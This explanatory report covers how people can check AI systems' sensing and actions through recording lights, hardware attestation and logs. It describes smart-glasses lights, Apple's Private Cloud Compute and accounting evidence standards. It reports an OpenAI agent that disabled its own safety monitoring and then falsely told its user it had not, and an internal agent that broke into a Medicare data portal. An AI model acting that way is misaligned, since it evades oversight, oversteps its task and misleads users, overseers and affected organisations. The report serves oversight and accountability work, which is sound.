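# How people can verify what an AI system sensed or did

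## What counts as evidence of what an AI system sensed or did

AI systems receive images and sound from cameras and microphones in glasses, phones and cars, and many also take actions. An agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, can send email, edit files or query a website without a person approving each step. Verifying what an AI system sensed or did means giving someone other than the system and its maker good grounds to believe a statement about it. Engineers have three main ways to do this. An indicator is a light, sound or on-screen mark that comes on when a sensor is active. Attestation is a signed statement from a machine's hardware about which software the machine is running. A log is a list of events that software records as it works. All three are older than today's AI systems, and researchers have been proposing ways to adapt them to AI since at least 2020.

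Without such evidence, people rely on what the system says when asked about its work, or on the word of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and usually holds its records. One case of each became public in 2026.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely told the user that it had not (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Someone relying only on the agent's answer would have concluded that nothing had changed. By June 2026, the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception.

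A case in Australia raised the question of relying on the operator's word. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the federal government heard nothing of it until September. The magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal agent, running without the safeguards usual in public models, was working on a request to research medical spending when it got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed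 Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, nearly three months after the breach by the count in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government then took another nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he also described its direct implications as minor.

In its email, OpenAI reported a weakness in the portal. Services Australia could test this for itself, and its staff had confirmed it by 15 September. OpenAI also reported that its review had found no evidence of the model reaching patient-level records, personal information or credentials. That may well be true, but it depends on OpenAI's reading of its own records, and the less complete those records are, the less a finding of "no evidence" shows. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence, which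 is more than many operators would do, but it would still have chosen which evidence to provide.

The public is in much the same position. OpenAI published the October case under a voluntary scheme that it had announced the month before in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Outsiders learn more from a company that publishes such reports than from one that does not, but they cannot count the incidents that the company missed or left out. The Australian government plans a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, or that refuse independent checks of their models.

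### Who needs the evidence

The user in the October case asked for a piece of work and got back a false report about it. A user in that position needs a way to compare the report with the result, such as a list of changed files from a source other than the agent. Users and owners are fairly well placed to get one because they hold the device or account and can look at its settings and often its history.

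A bystander is a person whom an AI system may sense or affect but who neither owns nor operates it. For example, a woman who sits down in a café opposite a stranger in smart glasses has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to go on talking. She has no account with the maker and no reason to carry a detector. She needs evidence immediately and without equipment, which is the argument for a small recording light on the frame. Even a flawless record in the maker's data centre can't help her make that decision, though it might help her in court a year later.

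Services Australia was also a bystander to an agent it had neither hired nor heard of. A light would not have helped it. People and organisations affected by an agent's actions need prompt notice, sent to somebody who will read it, with enough detail to look for traces on their own side.

Operators need evidence for their own use, even though they already hold much of it. OpenAI took until August to document something its own agent had done in June, and did so by reviewing a very large number of past runs. An operator in that situation needs records detailed enough to distinguish a break-in from ordinary work, and preferably an alert on the day it happens.

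An overseer is anyone charged with checking an AI system, such as an auditor, a regulator or a security team. An auditor can examine records months after the event, with software and expert help, and can ask further questions, so speed matters less to her than where the records came from. Financial auditors have long had rules about the sources of evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, states in *AS 1105* that evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and that evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence she gets second hand. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about whether a control works. When auditors use information that the company produced, they have to test its accuracy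 and completeness, or test the controls over both.

Another of the standard's rules, that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, applies to AI almost unchanged. If one piece of software wrote the whole log, an operator does not strengthen its case by handing over a million lines instead of a thousand. The comparison with accounting is limited, though, because an auditor can ask a company's customers, suppliers and banks, which keep their own books, while no outsider has records of much of what an agent does.

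### Four claims that people run together

Someone who complains that a device "was recording" may be making as many as four claims, each of which can be true when the next is false: that the sensor was on, that somebody kept the data, that a particular program processed the data, and that a particular action followed.

Suppose the light on the stranger's glasses is lit. If the light works as the maker intends, the woman opposite can infer that the camera is on. She cannot infer that anyone is keeping the pictures, because the wearer may be translating a menu while the software discards each frame. Even a copy stored on a server would not show which program had processed it, since a program that writes captions and one that matches faces can use the same file. If the face-matching program did run, it may have led to nothing, or it may have displayed her name on the wearer's phone.

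Reasoning backwards from a result to what the system sensed or did is no safer. A name on the wearer's phone shows only that some program obtained it, possibly from the café's booking list.

The claims also differ in how anyone could establish them. A person who is present has some chance of checking whether a sensor is on, since that concerns one place and one moment. No single record can establish that nobody kept the data, because that claim covers every copy on every machine. The best substitute is usually evidence about the program. If the only software that handled the picture contains no instruction to store it, there is some reason to think that no stored copy exists. OpenAI's assurance about patient records was also a negative claim, but about actions, and establishing it required a record with nothing relevant missing.

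### Indicators, attestation and logs

An indicator is the easiest of the three to use, because anyone who can see or hear it can read it without installing anything. But it shows the state of only one sensor at one moment and leaves no record. An unlit light may also mean either that the camera is off or that the light has failed.

Attestation and most trustworthy logs depend on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one comma in a long contract produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash nobody can in practice construct a second document that has the same one. So a person who writes down the fingerprint on Monday can calculate it again on Friday and see whether the contract has changed. This works only if Monday's fingerprint was kept somewhere safe, because anyone able to replace both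 the contract and the recorded fingerprint can change the text without leaving a mismatch.

A digital signature also identifies the signer, who creates it with a secret key and publishes a matching key that anybody can use to check it. The signature depends on every letter of the document, so nobody can move it to a different one. According to *Integrity authentication*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the assurance is that the data have not changed since somebody created the signature. A signature can therefore be valid even if the statement was false when the signer signed it.

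Attestation combines the two tools. It commonly relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The owner can cut the power but cannot see inside the environment or change the program's instructions. When a program starts there, the hardware takes its hash and signs a statement containing that hash, using a secret key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Someone far away can then compare the hash with that of a program whose code is open to inspection. If the two match, the machine is running that program, provided that the manufacturer and its chip deserve trust. Someone still has to read the code to find out whether the program is harmless. The statement also doesn't cover a second machine to which the operator may have sent the same data.

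A log is the only one of the three that can cover a whole sequence of actions. For an agent, the log is usually written by the harness, the software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and also records what happened during a run. This is practical because every instruction and result passes through the harness anyway, but it means that the software doing the work also writes the account of it. Designers can make such a log tamper-evident, so that readers can detect later changes to its entries, for example by including each entry's hash in the next entry.

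### A sealed diary

Tamper-evidence can show that a record has not changed since it was sealed, but not that the record was complete. Suppose a man keeps a diary for a year, and a notary seals it in an envelope on 31 December. If the seal is intact in March, whoever opens the envelope can be confident that nobody has changed a word since the diary was sealed. But if the man wrote nothing one Tuesday in May, the diary has no record of that day, even though the seal is intact.

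The diary has integrity because its entries have not changed since the notary sealed it. NIST similarly defines *data integrity* as the absence of unauthorised alteration since the data was created, transmitted or stored. But the diary lacks completeness, the property that every relevant event is in the record. Accountants treat completeness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. In the PCAOB standard, it means that the financial statements include all the transactions and accounts that belong in them, while "occurrence" means that the recorded transactions took place. An auditor can catch invented sales by starting with the books and looking for the matching deliveries, but to catch missing sales she has to start with the deliveries and look for them in the books.

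Readers of an agent's log can't tell from its length whether entries are missing, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a run will take. A daily diary is easier to check, since a reader can compare its dates with a calendar and see that a day is missing. Numbering the log's entries helps reveal whether one was later deleted, but not whether an event was never recorded.

Dai and colleagues distinguish three ways a record can be wrong: omission, where it leaves out something that happened; rewriting, where an entry differs from the event; and fabrication, where an entry describes something that never happened. If any of these occurs before the record is sealed, the seal will protect the faulty record just as well as it would have protected an accurate one.

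An independent record does help. This is a record of the same events kept by a party that the audited system and its harness do not control. The diarist's employer, for example, might have a timesheet for that Tuesday. In the Medicare case, the obvious place to look was the portal itself, since web servers commonly log the requests they receive, and OpenAI would not have controlled that log. An independent record can also have gaps, and someone has to think to check it. The tabled documents show that Services Australia began investigating only after the company's email.

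### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Evidence produced by the party whose conduct is in doubt may still be good, but something outside that party's control has to support it.

Kinds of evidence differ in who can check them. A passer-by can look at a light. Checking an attestation requires software and a published program to compare it with. Only people the operator admits, or must admit by law, can see its logs, and that rarely includes bystanders.

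Evidence of what an AI system sensed or did can be incomplete. An indicator light does not show whether data was stored, and an attestation that identifies a program does not list what the program did at a particular time. What a log leaves out depends on what its designers chose to record and whether the software actually recorded it.

When evidence fails, the failure can stop the process, as when a device receives no valid attestation and refuses to send its data. Other failures go unnoticed. A camera that is recording with a broken indicator light looks like one that is off, and a log that has stopped working looks like the log of a day when little happened. Evidence can also fail after somebody has found and reported the problem. OpenAI sent its notice about Medicare to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff found it almost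 36 hours later during a daily sweep.

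## Recording lights on laptops and smart glasses

At the start of the 2008 school year, the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave every enrolled student a MacBook. Software on the laptops let officials take pictures remotely through the built-in camera, and they took more than 30,000. Each time, a small green light came on briefly, which worried some teachers enough that they covered the cameras on their own laptops. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) describes this as a case in which the light worked, because it was the first sign that anyone was taking pictures. But the light could not show who was taking them or why, and the officials kept taking them for 18 months.

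### What an interlock promises

If software starts the camera and turns on the light as separate steps, the light is only as trustworthy as the software. The alternative is an interlock, a hardware link meant to stop the camera from working unless its light is on. With an interlock, the owner can rely on the light being on whenever the camera is capturing, without trusting any program on the machine. The light still doesn't show where the pictures go, and the owner has to be looking at the laptop to see it.

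How reliable a recording light is depends on how the hardware connects it to the camera. If one electrical signal turns on both the camera and the light, that design guards against software that tries to use the camera with the light off. But it may not guard against a burned-out light, because the signal still reaches the camera.

The camera in the school's MacBooks had a hardware interlock that was supposed to turn on the light whenever the image sensor sent out pictures. Brocker and Checkoway showed that a program could still record video with the light off, even without administrator rights. The affected machines were the iMac G5 and the early Intel-based iMacs, MacBooks and MacBook Pros, until roughly 2008. The researchers stressed that their result applied only to this first generation of built-in cameras, and they made no claim about the security of later ones.

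An attacker still had to get a program onto the laptop, but people who spied through webcams were already doing that. Brocker and Checkoway found users on their forums asking how to turn off the light, and others replying that nobody could because it was part of the hardware. An owner who believed this would have taken an unlit light as proof that no one was watching.

The interlock failed because it relied on parts of the camera that software on the laptop could reprogram. A light wired this way is reliable only while the camera follows its original instructions, which an intruder may be able to replace. Brocker and Checkoway concluded that, for the highest level of assurance, hardware alone should control the light. They also recommended that cameras accept new instructions only with a valid digital signature. They objected to webcams that let the owner turn off the light through software,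 because malware could do the same.

They reported the weakness to Apple in July 2013. Apple's staff followed up several times but did not tell them of any plan to deal with it. Redesigning the camera would have been the most thorough remedy, but it would not have protected people who already owned the old one.

### Laptops and phones today

Microsoft's hardware requirements for Windows machines now include a visible light that must be on whenever the camera's image processor is capturing data, according to its *Camera privacy shutters and kill switches*. Microsoft tells customers that Windows shows a notification when the camera turns on or off if the device has no camera light, and that it puts an icon in the taskbar while an app is using the microphone.

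Many laptops also have a shutter that slides over the lens. Microsoft's guidance is that software must never move it, so that anyone who sees a closed shutter can be sure the camera will stay blocked until somebody moves it by hand. Some users seem to value the fact that a shutter prevents capture, whereas a light only reports it. When a researcher at HP interviewed a small group of people about sensing devices, they did not feel they could trust a recording light and preferred designs that physically blocked or separated the sensor.

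Switches that cut off the camera are harder to judge by eye. Microsoft would like such a switch to disconnect the sensor electrically, but it says that image processors that fully support this are not yet on the market. In current designs, the camera's internal software stops the sensor or discards its pictures instead. An owner who sees a physical switch may reasonably assume that it disconnects the sensor electrically.

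Phones mostly show a coloured dot on the screen. Android's *Privacy indicators* describes how the operating system records each app's use of the camera and microphone and draws an icon from that record. Tapping the icon shows the names of apps that are using the sensor or stopped using it within the past 15 seconds, which a lamp cannot show. But the dot depends on the operating system's record, so an intruder who controls enough of the operating system may be able to hide it.

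Since iOS 14, iPhones have shown a green dot when the camera is on and an orange one when the microphone is on. Researchers at the security group Jamf Threat Labs found that the commercial spyware Predator could hide both dots while the phone went on working normally, as Smalley reported in *Predator spyware can turn off Apple indicators* in February 2026. Buyers of Predator have used it against politicians and activists, the people most likely to look for the dots. Jamf analyzed existing spyware and did not describe a new attack on the latest version of iOS, and heise online's *Spyware can disable camera and microphone indicator on iPhone* notes that the study left unclear whether the weaknesses Predator exploited had been fixed.

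On some devices, Apple has moved control of the on-screen dot from the main operating system to an isolated part of the chip. According to iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature*, the M4 iPad Pro was the first device to work this way. The MacBook Neo, a laptop with no separate camera light, uses a similar arrangement. Apple says its design prevents untrusted software, even with the highest privileges in macOS, from using the camera without visibly lighting the indicator. The developer Guilherme Rambo, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), judged this design "almost as secure" as a hardware light. The dot also shows when the microphone is in use, which a camera light does not.

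That is probably a good tradeoff for most owners, but it makes the evidence harder to check. An engineer with a circuit diagram can follow a wire from a lamp to a camera's power supply. To confirm what the isolated part of Apple's chip does, an outsider has to rely on Apple's word or on a specialist who has examined the chip. When the blog Schneier on Security (2026) discussed the design, the first reader to comment asked why Apple had not simply wired a light to the camera's power.

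### Do people notice?

Even a recording light that always works is useless to someone who does not see it. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether 98 people would notice a laptop's webcam light. The participants thought they were in a study of how people perform tasks on a computer. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes at a laptop reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk, and then did a short test on paper in front of the same laptop. At a random moment in each part, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and a blue light beside the lens came on.

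When the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam coming on during the computer task, and nobody mentioned it for the paper test. Given a list of events to choose from, 45% said a light had come on during the computer task and 5% said so for the paper test. The webcam recordings support these answers. Of the 94 people who let the researchers use their recordings, 46 looked at the camera during the computer task and four did during the paper test.

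Some people who noticed the light may not have known what it meant. Of the 44 people who reported a light during the computer task, 20 did not also tick the statement that the webcam had begun recording. Portnoff and colleagues acknowledge that some may instead have missed the instruction that they could tick more than one answer.

In a second experiment, with 81 people, the researchers showed one group a large red camera symbol that blinked on the screen, as well as the usual light. During the computer task, 93% of that group reported the indicator, against 41% of those who had only the light. For the paper test, the figures were 59% and 5%. But the symbol did not make people more likely to realise during the computer task that the webcam was recording. 25% of the group shown the symbol reported this, against 38% of the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

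Ten seconds is a short time, and someone spying for an hour would give the owner many more chances to look up. But these participants were sitting directly in front of the light. The researchers also surveyed 492 webcam owners online, and the results suggest that seeing the light may not help much either. Nineteen owners said their light had come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of them attributed this to normal behaviour or human error.

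### When the owner is the person to guard against

On a laptop, the light protects the owner from an intruder. The owner wants the light to work, and the intruder is usually far away and can attack it only through software, so a hardware link is a strong defence.

On smart glasses, the recording light protects bystanders from the owner. An owner who wants to film people secretly can take as long as he likes to alter the glasses, or pay somebody else to do it. The maker can only try to stop him remotely, such as by sending an update that makes the glasses check themselves for tampering. Bystanders cannot examine the glasses, and they never agreed to the terms of service that forbid tampering. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes this complaint in Hong's *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (2026): "They’re not making it safe for the people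 around the consumer."

Meta's glasses have had a recording light since the first model came out in 2021, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*. The white light on the front of the frame blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video, and it has no off switch. Every generation after the 2021 model, Ray-Ban Stories, also checks whether something is blocking the light. If so, the camera takes no pictures until the light is clear, according to Meta's July 2026 FAQ (Meta, 2026).

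A check of this kind addresses a weakness of the simplest laptop lights, which is that someone can block the light and record unnoticed. If the check works, the camera refuses to take pictures while the light is blocked. But in October 2025 it became clear that the glasses did not always detect the problem. 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist, Bong Kim, who disabled the light for a fee and had a growing list of customers around the United States. Afterwards the glasses looked new and took pictures as before. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added the case to its public monitor of AI incidents that month as *Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Hacked for Covert Surveillance* (2025).

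Others offered the same service. Social Media Today described advertisements promising to convert the glasses to a "stealth mode". Meta says it removes such advertisements, posts and marketplace listings, may ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against people who sell these services on its platforms or elsewhere.

In July 2026 Meta also updated the glasses to shut off the camera if they detect that somebody has tampered with or destroyed the light. According to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*, the update was mandatory and went to all Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses and to the new $300 Meta Glasses. Meta said that no other kind of camera had done this, which is plausible because phones and action cameras mostly have no light for bystanders.

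The glasses still checked the light only at the start of a recording, so they did not detect if it was covered later. On 27 August Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, announced another update that also stops the camera if the light becomes covered during recording. Android Authority criticized the earlier design in the title of its article, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026).

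*Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) lists details that Meta has not published about the August change, including how the glasses detect a blocked light, how often they check, and whether all three product lines behave the same way. The interval between checks determines how much a wearer can film before the camera stops. Kuo also cites an Engadget report from the same month that a two-dollar product could defeat the light without the glasses detecting it, and argues that a device's check on itself can be no stronger than the device's resistance to modification by its owner.

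In early September, Capelouto (2026) reported in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses* that Meta had turned off the cameras on thousands of glasses that had been tampered with. The company estimated that wearers had tampered with less than 0.1% of the glasses it had sold. It gave no exact count, but it sold 7 million pairs in 2025 alone, and 0.1% of those would be 7,000.

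Himel has taken the small share as a sign that the protections work. It does suggest that most wearers leave the light alone, but it is much weaker evidence about covert recording. Only Meta can count altered glasses, and it presumably counts what its glasses detect, so the figure would miss any pair whose alteration goes undetected. The number of altered glasses also does not show how many people their wearers have filmed. University of Sydney researchers, whose work Hong describes, analysed more than 350 videos in the "pick-up artist" genre, in which men approach women in public and film from their own point of view. They judged that 60% involved potentially harassing behaviour, and they found a relationship between how covert the recording device appeared and how severe the harassment was. Himel spoke of "a cat and mouse game" and did not expect it to end.

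### What bystanders see

Even on unaltered glasses, the light can only help people who see it and know what it is for. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild*, a 2019 study, shows that people can notice the light without understanding it. Snap's Spectacles, an earlier product, had a ring of lights that came on during recording. One wearer told the researchers that in most of his clips of people, they were asking what the light was, so he was already recording them when they asked.

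The light on Meta's glasses is smaller. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos by owners of such glasses, reports that some wearers found the light hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. Many bystanders did not know its purpose, partly because it did not blink red, which people associate with recording. One wearer said he was pleased that his fiancée, who disliked him taking pictures with his phone, did not notice when he used the glasses.

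Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked a larger group directly. They surveyed 525 people in mainland China, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered the lights on such glasses sufficient. The participants could give several reasons why a light might fall short:

| Reason | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
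| Too small and easily overlooked | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Meaningless to people who do not know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Somebody can deliberately block it | 41.3% | 30.6% |

The survey collected opinions about the lights from people who were unusually well informed. More than 80% had a bachelor's degree. Before answering, every participant looked at annotated photographs showing where the light is and read an explanation of what it signals. A stranger in a café gets neither, so the survey may well understate how many people would miss or misread the light.

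Nobody seems to have done for glasses the kind of experiment that Portnoff and colleagues did for webcams, in which the light comes on without warning and the researchers count who notices. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research on the subject, notes that one study relied on wearers' experiences and their accounts of bystanders, and did not directly measure how often bystanders detect a recording. The best figures available come from people sitting at a laptop with the light in front of them. A bystander would be less likely than a laptop user to see the light on a pair of glasses if she were several metres away, talking to someone else and facing another direction, though a blinking light is hard to miss if she is looking straight at the wearer's face.

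Wang and colleagues also asked the bystanders what they would do if somebody were recording near them with such glasses. Depending on the setting, between 65% and 90% said they would take some defensive action, most often avoiding the camera. People do not always do what they say they would in a survey, but a bystander who would have moved to another table cannot make that choice if she does not see the recording light.

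### A light or a sound

Sound alerts were the most popular addition to the glasses, favoured by 72% of the same bystanders and 59% of wearers. Unlike a light, a sound can alert people who are facing away or cannot see, and sunlight does not make it harder to notice.

Meta's glasses make a shutter noise that the wearer can hear, but the company rejected making it audible at a distance, which it says "simply" isn't practical. It says that a light is familiar from laptops and older video cameras, and that it tested brightness and blinking to find a light that people could see in daytime. It also points out that phones have no such light.

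The practical objection to a recording sound has some merit. A single click is enough for a photo, but during a ten-minute video the sound would have to repeat to warn people who arrive later, and on a noisy street it would have to be loud. In a second study, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced user, about twelve ways to protect bystanders. They concluded that making a recording more noticeable also makes it more disruptive.

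The argument from familiarity is weaker. Many of Portnoff's participants apparently failed to interpret the laptop light, and Meta's light is not the red that people expect. The comparison with phones leaves out that a person filming with a phone generally has to hold it up. The lawyer Gene Kang told Hong that a person will know if a phone is pointed at her face, and that if she does nothing, there may be an argument that she has consented. With glasses, people have to rely mostly on the light to know that they are being filmed.

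Meta seems to accept that the public needs to be taught what the light means. Alongside the August update, it began an advertising campaign, and one of its first billboards, in Los Angeles, reads in part: "The light lets everyone around you know when you do." Kuo takes this as an admission that the light is a social convention, which hardware can make hard to break but which works only if people understand it. The campaign could help people understand it, but it could also lead more of them to treat an unlit light as a guarantee that the glasses aren't recording, which it isn't on altered glasses.

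A device that checks its own warning might narrow the gap between the signal it sends and the one bystanders receive. In a patent application published in August 2026, which Kuo describes, Apple proposes that a protected audio processor play a sound when a device captures something, and that a separate protected microphone confirm that the sound came out. Apple has not shipped this design, and a patent application is no sign that it will. The design differs from Meta's check mainly by keeping the evidence in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot reach. Bystanders would still have to hear the sound and recognise it.

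### Checking with a separate device

The methods described so far all rely on the device with the camera to provide information about itself. A bystander with her own detector would have independent evidence.

Nearby Glasses, a free app by professor Yves Jeanrenaud, is the closest thing to a public tool and has more than 100,000 downloads from Google's app store. It notifies users when Meta's glasses are nearby but does not show whether they are recording. In a place where many people wear the glasses just to listen to music, its warnings will often be correct but of little use. Users must also have installed the app before the encounter. Jeanrenaud calls it "an imperfect approach" and says it will probably always be one.

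Some institutions check only whether a visitor is wearing glasses with cameras. In July 2026, Kuo reports, the New York courts banned such glasses from over 1,240 of their buildings, and the Philadelphia courts then did the same. A guard at the door can see the glasses but can't reliably find out what they will do inside. With a ban, the courts don't have to rely on the recording light, but they also exclude people who use the glasses for good reasons, such as blind people who have them read text aloud.

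### Sensing without footage

The week Meta announced its July update, the Financial Times reported that the company was testing prototype glasses with a feature called "super sensing". According to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), the glasses collect audio continuously and take photos every few seconds so that the wearer can later ask an AI system about what he saw or heard. Executives have discussed leaving the recording light off while the feature runs. Tom's Guide's *I praised Meta’s smart glasses privacy update yesterday* gives "LED fatigue" as the reason. According to the Financial Times, Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and the user could not access them either.

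The plans may change, and The Decoder's *Meta tests always-on AI glasses that capture your entire day* mentions an internal debate over privacy. Meta told Fortune that it does not comment on internal prototypes and that its glasses "need to be loved" by wearers and the people around them. Mark McCreary, a partner at the law firm Fox Rothschild, welcomed the protection against tampering but thought it seemed inconsistent with the prototype. He said a cynic might see the protection as a distraction from the prototype.

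The two are easier to reconcile after a close reading of Meta's description of the light. The company says the light blinks when the glasses capture content "for your gallery", and Himel used nearly the same words in August. By that definition, the light signals that the wearer is getting a picture he can keep. Glasses that photograph a room every few seconds and put nothing in a gallery would not have to turn it on. Microsoft's general rule for laptops instead requires the light whenever the camera's processor is capturing, whatever happens to the pictures next. But its requirements for the light change for always-on features, such as detecting whether somebody is in front of the computer, when a dedicated chip is the only thing using the camera.

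There is a reasonable argument for such exceptions. If the light on a pair of glasses stayed on all day, it would no longer show when the wearer starts filming, and people would soon stop looking at it. A sensor that reports only whether a chair is occupied also seems much less intrusive than a video.

This is hard to extend to a device that answers questions about the wearer's day. If the wearer can ask in the evening what a colleague said at lunch, the system must have kept something from lunch, perhaps a transcript, a summary or a description of the scene. Deleting the audio would remove the colleague's voice but leave a record of what she said, which would matter more to many bystanders than the footage. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, bystanders wanted significantly more control over data sharing than wearers were willing to give, and the difference was especially large for strangers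 in a gym.

Smart glasses could use two signals, such as a steady light while they are sensing and a blinking one while the wearer is saving pictures. This would keep the information the current light gives and also warn people when the glasses are sensing without saving. But people would have to tell two signals apart, and many do not understand the existing one. If there can be only one signal, it is probably better to tie it to the sensor, because a bystander, or a tester working for her, can check whether the light goes on and off with the camera. If the light stays dark because the maker keeps no footage, she has to trust a claim about software and storage that she cannot check on the spot.

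## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of which software is running

Many AI models are too large to run on a phone or a pair of glasses, so the device sends the user's question, often with a photo or document, to a server in a data centre. An indicator light can't show whether that server deletes the data, keeps a copy or passes it to another program. The company may promise in its privacy policy to keep nothing, but users have mostly had to take its word for that.

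Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 post by the company's security engineers, explains why a cloud service's promise not to log certain data is hard to check and hard to keep. Researchers generally have no way to verify it. A software update may add routine logging that happens to capture something sensitive, and troubleshooting may leave thousands of requests in a log. Administrators who deal with outages usually have very broad access to the servers. Publishing the source code would not make the promise verifiable, because a user's device has no widely available way to confirm that the server is running that code unmodified.

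Private Cloud Compute handles requests from Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, that are too demanding for the user's own device. End-to-end encryption lets a messaging company's servers pass on messages that they cannot read, but an AI model needs the plain text of an email to summarise it, so some server has to have that text. The user's privacy then depends on which program the server is running, and Private Cloud Compute lets a phone check this before it sends anything.

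### How the phone checks a server

Suppose a man asks his iPhone to summarise an email from his doctor, and the phone needs Private Cloud Compute to do it. The evidence he relies on dates from when Apple finished the current version, or build, of the server software. Apple calculates hashes of all the code in a build and enters them in a transparency log, a public list that Apple can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, a structure in which changing any old entry changes the hash of the whole list. Apple also promised to publish the software of every build it puts into service, including the operating system, so that anyone can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the log.

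When one of Apple's servers starts up, its chip allows only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and nobody can add more code while the server is running. The server then produces an attestation containing the hashes of its software and a public key, which a phone can use to encrypt data for that server alone. The matching secret key stays in a protected part of the chip, and Apple says nobody can copy or extract it.

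The data centre sends the man's phone a short list of servers that are probably free. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues only to servers that have passed its hardware checks, and compares the hashes in the server's attestation with the log. It encrypts the email only for servers that pass. If none pass, the email stays on the phone. The machines that route the request through the data centre don't have the key to decrypt the email.

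The server is supposed to write the summary, send it back and then delete the data. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use. The software has no general-purpose logging, only a fixed set of reports that Apple has reviewed in advance. The encryption keys for the server's storage change at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable. The attestation does not show any of this directly, so someone has to examine the build to find out whether it deletes the email.

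The log matters because Apple signs all the software. Without it, Apple could, by choice or under a court order, sign a special build that copied every request and install it on a few servers. Those servers' attestations would still be valid. Phones accept only builds in the log, so Apple would have to list the special build in public, where researchers could notice it and ask for the software behind it. Apple could still deploy such a build, but it would be hard to hide.

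This protection can be slow. Apple committed to publishing each build within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, phones may be sending requests to software that no outsider has been able to inspect. Apple cannot later publish a harmless build in its place, because the original's hash is already public, so researchers could still catch a bad build, but it might have handled users' email for up to three months by then.

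Apple also tried to prevent attacks on particular people. Requests carry nothing that identifies the user to the routing machines, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so someone who took over a single server could not steer the man's requests to it. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the relay operators are Fastly and Cloudflare, and if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and direct that user's requests to a compromised server. Users therefore have to trust that either Apple or the relay companies would refuse to collude.

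If the phone finds inconsistencies in the log, it shows an alert and does not send the request. Apple says on its support page that the cause may be an outage, a communication problem or, very rarely, a sophisticated attacker. It advises users to check its status page and, if that shows no outage, to contact Apple Support, so users depend on Apple to find out why the check failed.

### What outsiders can inspect

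Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company released in 2024 for checking these claims. Anyone with a recent enough Mac can list the builds in the log, verify that the log is consistent, and download a build. They can then start the build in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, where they can send requests to a demonstration model and change the software to see how it behaves. For instance, a researcher could submit an invented email and then look for traces of it.

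The simulated server differs slightly from a real one, and researchers cannot use it to find faults in the physical hardware. Apple published the source code for only some important components, including those that create and check attestations and the one that filters reports leaving the server. Researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which is much slower.

Apple also offers rewards to encourage people to examine the software it publishes. They range from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data to $1 million for an attack that gives an outsider full control over what runs on a server. Apple pays up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

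In its privacy notice of September 2026, Apple describes a simpler tool for users, a setting that makes the phone record the requests it sends to Private Cloud Compute. The owner can export this record as a file, though it may omit recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. The record can show the owner that the phone sent a request, but the phone has no way to record what the server did with it. Apple may separately collect a request's approximate size, the feature involved and how long it took, but says it does not link this data to the owner's account.

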